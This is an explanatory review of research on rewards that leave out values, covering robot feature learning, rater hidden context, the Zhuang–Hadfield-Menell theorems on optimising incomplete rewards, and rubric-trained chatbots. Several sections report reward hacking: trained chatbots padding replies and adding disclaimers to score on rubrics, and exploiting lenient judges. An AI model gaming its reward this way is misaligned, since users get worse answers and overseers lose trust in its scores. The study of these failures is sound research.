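In the recorded data, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to correct. The researchers used these recordings to convert β̂ into a probability that a push concerned a known feature, and the robot scaled its learning accordingly. A push that no listed feature could explain left the weights almost unchanged.

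They tested this rule on another 12 people, ten with technical backgrounds. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the standard rule and the new one, without knowing how either worked.

When the feature was missing, the new rule kept the robot significantly closer to the desired path, as measured by the features (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two rules performed about equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new rule, but they didn't feel that the robot completed the task or understood them any better. This makes sense, since the robot's only response to a push that its features didn't explain well was to learn less from it. The researchers showed everyone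 the desired path beforehand, so the study doesn't test how well the method works when people have their own, differing preferences.

A low β̂ is a sign that a feature may be missing, but it doesn't identify the feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot should ideally do that too, and that a single correction provides very little data for it.

### When the wrong explanation fits well

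The same group extended the method from pushes to complete demonstrations. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had 12 people guide the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. (Their paper also includes the earlier user study with the same figures, so it is not a replication.) The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It assumed that

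P(path) is proportional to e^(−β × cost of path)

The higher β is, the more closely the person followed the cost, and if β is near 0, they might have chosen any path. The robot compared 19 sets of weights, each paired with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and found which combinations best explained the demonstrations.

When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, β was high for the right weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. They also asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. In those demonstrations, β was low for every set of weights, so the method had detected that a feature was missing.

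The researchers then changed the starting position. Some people's paths now kept the cup away from the laptop as well as from their bodies. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest route that avoided their bodies. From one of these paths, the robot correctly inferred that it had no good explanation for the person's choice. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot still gave some extra weight to avoiding the laptop, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding it.

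This is an example of the omitted-variable formula, and it shows the main weakness of the remedy. The robot's confidence depends on how much behaviour the listed features leave unexplained, which u represents in the formula. When a listed feature closely tracks the missing one, little is left unexplained, so the robot can be confident and wrong. More varied demonstrations, such as some with the laptop moved, help by breaking the correlation.

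The method can also report a missing feature when none is missing. The robot had a feature for distance from the table, added up over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration moved the cup down at once and kept it low. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at any goal the robot could represent, although all 12 together led the robot to the right weights. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a mistaken assumption about how people choose. They also expect detection to be harder in more flexible models, where some combination of features can explain almost any single demonstration.

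### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask a person to teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to do this called a feature trace. If β falls below a threshold after a correction, the robot asks the person to move its arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, someone might start with the cup directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this in other directions.

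The feature should decrease at every step of a trace, so each trace gives an ordering of its positions. A trace with 39 recorded positions, the average in the experiments, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. The method also treats the starting points of different traces as equal, and likewise the end points. Including these equalities, ten average traces yield 7,500 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then learns the weight from the original correction.

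This approach can add a feature that was not on the list. In tests with a real robot arm, the robot began with two features, one irrelevant to the task, and had to learn a third. At every amount of data tested, its learned reward was closer to the true one than the reward from another method, which trained a neural network directly on demonstrations of the whole task. This was true even though the other method was trained on more recorded positions.

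Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach three features using a simulated arm. The features they taught were much closer to experts' features than to random ones. They did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.096), but with so few participants this doesn't show that the two groups taught equally well. All 12 had technical backgrounds. More importantly, the researchers told them which features to teach. In ordinary use, a person would have to work out what was bothering them and then demonstrate it, and Bobu and colleagues point out that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

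The new feature is also limited to what the robot can measure. The network learned either from the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects or from the orientation of its hand. A person couldn't teach a robot with no temperature sensor to treat hot drinks differently. Even when both positions and orientations were available, supplying them together made training difficult because of accidental correlations between the two, so the researchers gave the network one or the other. Somebody still had to know which kind of measurement was relevant, because the network could credit the wrong one, much as a reward model can credit a listed feature for the effect of a missing one.

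A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), covers a version in which people teach every feature separately before teaching how the features combine. In this version, people have to think of the features in advance because there is no failed correction to prompt them. In both versions, the learned feature is a neural network, so it is as hard to inspect as the honesty score of Laguna and colleagues.

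### Asking which features made the difference

A reward model might avoid some of this confusion if people explained their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two examples they prefer, both overall and on each listed feature. In their main task, the examples are mushrooms that differ in features such as colour, shape and weight. The reward is a weighted sum, and training minimises a combination of two penalties, one for mispredicting overall choices and one for mispredicting the answers about features.

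People can also say which features mattered to them. The method then assumes that the features they left out were irrelevant and creates new training examples by swapping those features' values. Suppose someone prefers an accurate 300-word reply to a less accurate 200-word reply and mentions only accuracy. The method adds a second pair in which the accurate reply has 200 words and the other has 300, with the same preference. Together, the two pairs provide no evidence for giving length any weight.

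In experiments on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, this approach learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than training on overall choices alone. In a user study, the additional questions did not significantly increase people's effort.

Swapping breaks accidental correlations between listed features, but it can't add a missing feature to the list. If the list includes length but not accuracy, the model can't use the answer of a person who says "I chose this one because it's right." The questions could still reveal a problem, because this person would choose the longer reply but say they preferred the shorter length, and a model whose only feature is length can't satisfy both answers. An attentive designer would infer that a feature was missing. The method has no step for detecting the contradiction, and its combined penalty produces a compromise weight.

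The assumption about unmentioned features is also risky, since people may not mention what they take for granted. Feature values are also harder to swap in text. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of toxicity, which can't be swapped between two replies as easily as weight can between two mushrooms.

### Features that people taught poorly

A listed feature can look unimportant because people forgot to pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances. From these demonstrations alone, a robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on keeping the cup upright to control its distance from the laptop.

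Their model gives every feature a weight θᵢ and an attention level βᵢ, and the probability of a demonstration depends only on the products θᵢβᵢ. The product is 0 for a feature with a weight of 0 and an attention level of 1, and also for one with a weight of 5 and an attention level of 0. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these cases.

The robot looks for features whose values vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulated demonstrators to establish how much variation is normal. It then tells the person it is uncertain about, say, the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns, it assumes the new demonstrations are informative about the named feature and the original ones about the rest.

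Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave additional demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the neglected feature. Performance improved by 0.021 in the last condition and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the others, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set.

Most of this small gain came from the robot's assumption about attention. Without it, demonstrations given after an explanation led to a fall of 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanations did affect what people did. Nearly everyone who received one reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas people who had only watched the robot often guessed wrong about what it needed to learn. The researchers made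 sure the robot always named the right feature, so this study doesn't test whether it can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. They tested that with simulated people.

Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. The robot can't calculate how much an unlisted feature varies, so it never asks about that feature. In experiments with irrelevant objects on the table, the language model GPT-5.2 shortened the list by removing features it judged unnecessary for the task. This step can remove a value from consideration but can't add one, and GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject any feature whose importance was unclear.

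The same researchers later replaced the extra demonstrations with questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two possible movements and asks which is better. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and sets the weights of apparently irrelevant ones close to zero. It then chooses questions about the neglected features because those are the ones it is still uncertain about.

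In simulations, this method did 13.0% better than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted starting point and an explanation of what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better still. Here too, the researchers supplied the correct classification of features. When the robot classifies features itself and mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good information and performs worse until the answers to its questions replace that information.

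Focusing on one feature has another drawback. In simulations where only one feature was neglected, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how people felt about the neglected feature but not how it should trade off against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues again assume a list of candidate features, so their questions can correct the weight of a listed feature but can't reveal an unlisted one.

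### What the person could see

Leaving out facts about the person giving feedback rather than the outcome, such as which options the person noticed, can also distort the weights. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet on the shelf that holds more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

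The mistake comes from the denominator of the choice model. The probability of choosing c from a set of options C is

P(c) = e^(βr(c)) / (the sum of e^(βr(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

If the shopper noticed only one packet, C has one member and the probability is 1 whatever the shopper values, so the purchase contains no information about their preferences. If the robot includes the second packet in C, it treats the purchase as evidence that the first has a higher reward. Lang and Forré's code reviewer, who overlooked a security flaw, poses a similar problem, except that the reviewer saw the program and misjudged it.

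Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch between the options a person has and the options a robot assumes they have. In each kind, the typical mistake did not change the robot's behaviour. They also proved that mistakes cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from the real set of options as from the assumed one, and the robot is as likely to mistake the smaller set for the larger as the reverse.

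By far the worst results came when each set contained options the other lacked and only the robot's included the best one. The robot could then infer that the person wanted the opposite of what they did want. In a more realistic simulation, a person considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, although a route that never reached it would have avoided all the lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the safer route, and learned a badly wrong reward. These experiments used small artificial grids and simulated people, so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

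### Pooled ratings from people with different aims

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the rater is, what instructions they had and even random lapses.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and prefer replies without this information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value when a reply mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average gain is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but the reply that mentions the grant loses four comparisons in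 five. To match its 0.2 probability of being preferred, the Bradley–Terry model has to give it a reward 1.39 lower than the reply that leaves the grant out.

A model trained on numerical ratings would have learned the average, 3.2. Comparisons record which reply a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model, trained equally on all pairs, ranks options by Borda count, a voting measure that here equals the average probability that an option beats the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ranking by Borda count and ranking by average value give the same order if differences between raters affect every option in the same way, much as an omitted feature does no harm on average while its correlations stay the same.

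Adding the user's income to a linear reward would not solve the problem, because income is the same for both replies and cancels out, as grief did in the example about jokes. The same repairs apply. Pooling also gives raters a reason to be dishonest, because under Borda count a person can sometimes help their favourite option by ranking its closest rival below their true preference.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. They then calculate

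r² = variance between replies / (variance between replies + average variance within a reply's range)

A value of 1 means that the replies account for all the variation. The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They also trained ordinary reward models on the same data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

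| Training data | r² | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the two halves left the model with no information about each rater's aim, and r² fell sharply. The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks, apparently because the helpfulness of those answers raised their scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each reply more cautiously, near the bottom of its predicted range. One version of their model then scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

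Like β̂ for the robot arm, r² can show that something is missing but not what it is. Raters with different incomes could produce the same low value as raters with different instructions. The value of r² also depends on the type of model. A second version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, the same as the first version gave for the pooled data. Dong and colleagues' method of dividing a reward model's error doesn't identify the cause either.

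If developers know each rater's aim, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them openly. But developers often have no record of these aims. Two raters may read the same instructions differently without either realising it.

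## What optimisation does to values the model leaves out

The reward formula is built from three ratings, and its score does not depend on whether a reply leaves the decision about the ageing father to his daughter. Training on it would therefore neither encourage nor discourage such replies, and the chatbot would probably keep whatever habit it already had.

A value that the reward model leaves out is at risk when respecting it uses up something needed to raise the reward. Suppose a woman asks about care for her father, replies can't exceed 200 words, and the reward rises with every care option a reply covers. A reply that leaves the decision to her uses 40 words to ask what she and her father want. Replacing those words with another option would raise the reward, so training will favour the replacement even though no feature penalises asking.

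### A model of shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out how far such trades can go. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, each with a minimum value, and more of any attribute is better. A robot acts for the person, but its reward depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The robot keeps changing the world to maximise its reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such problems to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe.

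By Theorem 1, if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its reward is at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could earn a higher reward by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute included in the reward, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' interactions, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the four values to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the reward counts only revenue and interaction quality.

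Suppose no value can fall below 0 and the system starts at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), in the order above. The table shows one possible route, where the two listed values stay equal to each other, as do the two omitted ones.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
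| 6.4 | 3.01 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises the total at first, because revenue and quality start out low. The total peaks at 20, falls back to its starting level when the reward reaches 12.8, and ends at 14.1. The last step has the worst trade-off in the table, raising the reward by 0.14 while lowering variety and well-being by a combined 2.

Whether full optimisation does harm depends on the starting point. From (1, 1, 1, 1) it would end in the same place and raise the total from 4 to 14.1.

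### When the loss has no limit

The minimum of 0 limits the damage in this example. Theorem 2 covers attributes that can fall much further. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level of utility.

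If this condition holds for every utility level, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. Among the achievable states at or above that level, one has the highest reward. Shifting a little from an omitted attribute to a listed one produces a state with a higher reward. The states with the highest reward therefore lie below the chosen level, and the robot must eventually fall below it too. Conversely, where the condition fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

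Suppose two attributes must add up to at most 10, and a robot counts only the first. If utility is the sum of the two, the robot can move from (5, 5) to (1000, −990) without lowering it, because every trade is one for one. If each attribute s is instead worth 1 − e^(−s), extra units matter less and less, and the robot's trades reduce utility from 1.99 at (5, 5) to 1.00 at (10, 0) and −146 at (15, −5).

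Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this pattern using sensitivity, the change in utility per unit of shared resource spent on an attribute. Under some further technical conditions, the loss is unlimited if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Most things people value plausibly behave this way over some range, though few of those things can decrease without limit.

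### Trade-offs and stopping early

These theorems assume that every omitted attribute uses resources that a listed one could use instead. If the recommender could vary its content without losing revenue, cutting variety would earn no extra reward, although variety might still drift. If revenue could rise only when well-being did, optimising revenue would improve both.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in specifying a reward, however small, leaves room for some catastrophic reward function. The proof uses an unnatural function constructed for the purpose, and other imperfect rewards can be harmless. The paper also suggests, without proof, that natural rewards close to human values would mostly be safe.

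The amount of optimisation matters too. A recommender that stopped at a reward of 10 would reach the best possible total. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed a similar rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on other medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies against the same physician-written rubrics. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Because the judges used the same criteria, the growing gap reflects judging errors, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing criteria.

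As a remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion earned points every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's score then fell from its peak by 18.0 points with 30% ignored and 16.4 with 50% ignored, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used. Skipping criteria at random makes them harder to exploit but can't reward a value that none of them mentions. Stopping training at the peak would avoid most of the decline, but finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

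### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. One is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is an equal gain in utility. This is safe, but it achieves almost nothing in the recommender. With variety and well-being held at 6.4, revenue and quality rise only from 3 to about 3.007, because the system already uses nearly all its resources. The robot would also have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as a fundamentally difficult problem.

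The other remedy is for a person to switch the robot off or change its reward at regular intervals. This is useless against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward before the person reacted. The only safe choice would be to switch that robot off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as this helps a listed one.

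For an efficient robot, Theorem 3 guarantees that small gains in reward also raise utility, provided the reward includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2s), where s is its current value. At the start, sensitivity is 0.17 for revenue and quality and 0.08 for variety and well-being, so the designers were right to include revenue and quality. When all four values reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the system should be switched off. The robot must change the world slowly enough for a person to respond, and must not interfere with the switch.

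Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the reward lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. From (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), the first round could trade variety for revenue until both are about 5. The second would do the same with well-being and quality, bringing the total to 20. (This guarantee also assumes that gains in utility don't accelerate as attributes grow and that resource costs don't fall.)

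Both forms of the interactive remedy require a person to know how much every attribute currently matters. The remedy therefore can't help with a value nobody has thought of, and neither can Haug and colleagues' method for choosing features.

### A rubric that mostly rewards presence

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what optimising an incomplete rubric does to a real chatbot. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results but was not used in training.

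The researchers gave the panel the same replies and rubrics to find the training judge's errors. They looked at criteria the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a claim that the reply only implied.

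To find gaps in the rubric, the panel models compared replies from before and after training, both with the rubric and without it. On 500 medical prompts, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B 85.8% of the time, while judges without it preferred the base model, from before this training, 78.4% of the time. Excluding ties, 432 prompts had a majority winner under both methods. On 304 of these, judges preferred the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it. The reverse happened on only 8.

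Without the rubric, the judges also scored both sets of replies from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

(The 0.01 mismatch for relevance is due to rounding.) Overall quality still fell with a better training judge, but by less. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by about 1 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

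The content of the rubrics suggests why. A language model sorted all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward a reply for containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which reward a reply for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules, made up 8.6%. The other 1.1% fitted neither group. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or irrelevant.

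During training, the share of presence-based weight that replies satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence-based weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Conciseness fits the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell well, since almost any added fact or disclaimer might earn points and the rubric barely penalises length. Accuracy fits less clearly. The rubrics gave 3.6% of their weight to criteria for correctness, and the trained model met slightly more of them. Among replies to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Much of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from the chatbot making more claims.

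Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a second model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria, which would test their explanation directly. They trained each configuration only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result. The judges were all language models. Each panel member agreed reasonably well with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria, but the experts did not compare whole replies.

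The judges without the rubric also had a feature list. Their instructions named five dimensions, including conciseness, and told them to score a long reply with several errors below a shorter accurate one. A patient who wanted every possibility spelled out might have preferred the trained model more often than the panel did.

The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's overall quality fell by 0.24 points there, and the rubric and the rubric-free judges disagreed in the same direction on 33% of the decided prompts, compared with 70% before. But the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so this comparison can't establish whether training on more balanced rubrics would have done less damage.

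### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it more to the weighted sum than to the missing criteria. In a sum, points for advice that nobody requested can offset points lost for missing the decision that matters. Asked about a baby with a fever, a chatbot trained on an additive rubric wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the reply not bury the referral to a doctor.

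The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

The ProRubric method sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A reply earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, three about getting a baby seen by a doctor and three about keeping it comfortable. A reply that meets everything except the instruction to see a doctor scores 5/6, or 0.83, if the weights of the criteria it meets are added up. If each set of three is a group that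 counts only when all three criteria are met, the reply scores 3/6, or 0.50.

The main test used Qwen3-4B, with three training runs per method. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed, conversation-specific criteria, which are similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
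|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with replies limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with one appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost with the sum. This is good evidence that the form of the reward matters, and the repeated training runs strengthen it. Adding one criterion, which requires the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered almost as much, which also supports the explanation of Mahmoud and colleagues. ProRubric itself changes more than the form, because its failure clauses can rule out things that no original criterion mentioned,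 such as a needless high-risk test. With the added criterion as well, ProRubric reached 43.1.

Even that is well below the untrained model. The reward still adds the groups' scores together, so more material can earn more points. ProRubric's replies averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The results also varied by field. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little. In creative and practical writing, training on an ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, for which the researchers have no settled explanation.

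These repairs make the reward harder to interpret. The judge gives one verdict on a paragraph that combines several requirements, so the verdict doesn't show which requirement the reply failed. Scoring the whole list at once, which did equally well here, shows even less. The appropriateness scores also come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though it agreed with physicians on such criteria almost as much as the average physician did (0.62 versus 0.65, on a scale up to 1).

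### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric can also change as a chatbot learns to exploit it. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) focus on judges that give credit for things a reply doesn't contain. For example, a criterion might require a chatbot to ask where a patient lives, and the judge might accept a remark that guidelines differ by region. To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

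For each criterion, their method has the judge score whether the reply satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims, and then uses the lowest score. Between stages of training, a language model rewrites unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Another step gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the chatbot fails most often.

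On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, three models trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than after standard training with a fixed judge. Other training algorithms closed most of that gap. For Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric reached 76.8% accuracy and the best alternative reached 76.6%. Each result comes from a single training run. Retraining from the start with only the finished rubric recovered 5.0% of the improvement on one benchmark and 20.7% on another, which suggests that the extra checks and the timing of changes to the rubric matter more than its final wording.

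Every revision must preserve the requirements of the initial rubric, so this process can't add a missing value. The researchers instead added one by hand, multiplying the whole rubric reward by a factor that falls when a reply is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. They kept this factor in every version they compared, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it contributed.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, a language model compares replies from the current chatbot with replies from an earlier version. It then writes new weighted criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover, usually about eight per prompt after removing duplicates. This can catch tricks that appear only during training, such as the chatbot calling its own advice "the most relevant". Many of the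 new criteria rewarded evidence or practical advice, and some discouraged excessive detail.

With fixed rubrics written by people, the trained chatbot won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, and with the growing rubric it won up to 55.0%. Correcting for reply length reduced that gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer replies may explain much of the improvement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with definite answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

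Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far missing criteria can mislead training. If the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, the error in each training update is at most

G × (the sum of the sizes of the missing weights),

where G depends on how strongly the chatbot's reply probabilities respond to changes in its internal settings. If criteria with weights of 3 and 2 are missing, the bound is 5G, and adding the first reduces it to 2G. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. It also doesn't help anyone find the missing criteria, and Rezaei and colleagues describe their method as a step towards reducing the missing weight, not a complete recovery of the true list.

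Other researchers add penalties instead of new goals. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a system called DR Tulu keeps writing negative rules as its chatbot discovers loopholes. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such methods respond only to behaviour the chatbot has already produced. It instead proposes simulating a chatbot that exploits the rubric and repairing the faults before training begins.

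Comparing replies can also miss a value that both replies neglect. Rezaei and colleagues instructed their language model to take every new criterion from one of the two replies and not to draw on its own knowledge. If both replies tell the woman which care her father should have, the model has no difference between them from which to write a criterion about leaving the decision to her.

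## Concept bottleneck models and information that leaks past the concepts

In many transparent reward models, a neural network computes the feature values from the whole reply. Suppose it gives slightly higher honesty scores to replies that leave decisions to the user. The honesty score then no longer measures only honesty, and the formula rewards leaving decisions to the user even though it has no feature for that. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models that classify images.

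### From input to concepts to decision

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design and tested it on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists rate, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. In the other, it identified 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wing is red.

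A neural network, g, turns the image x into a predicted value for each concept, ĉ = g(x). A smaller function, f, turns those values into the decision, f(ĉ). Because f never sees the image, anything that affects the decision has to pass through the predicted concepts. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match people's labels for its concept. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

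| Training | How the parts learn | X-ray error (grades) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | g learns concepts from images; f learns decisions from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | g learns first; f then learns from g's predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | g and f learn together, minimising decision error + λ × concept error | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | Ignores the concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

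In joint training, λ sets how much weight the concept labels get. When λ is small, g's outputs can differ from the labels wherever this improves the decision.

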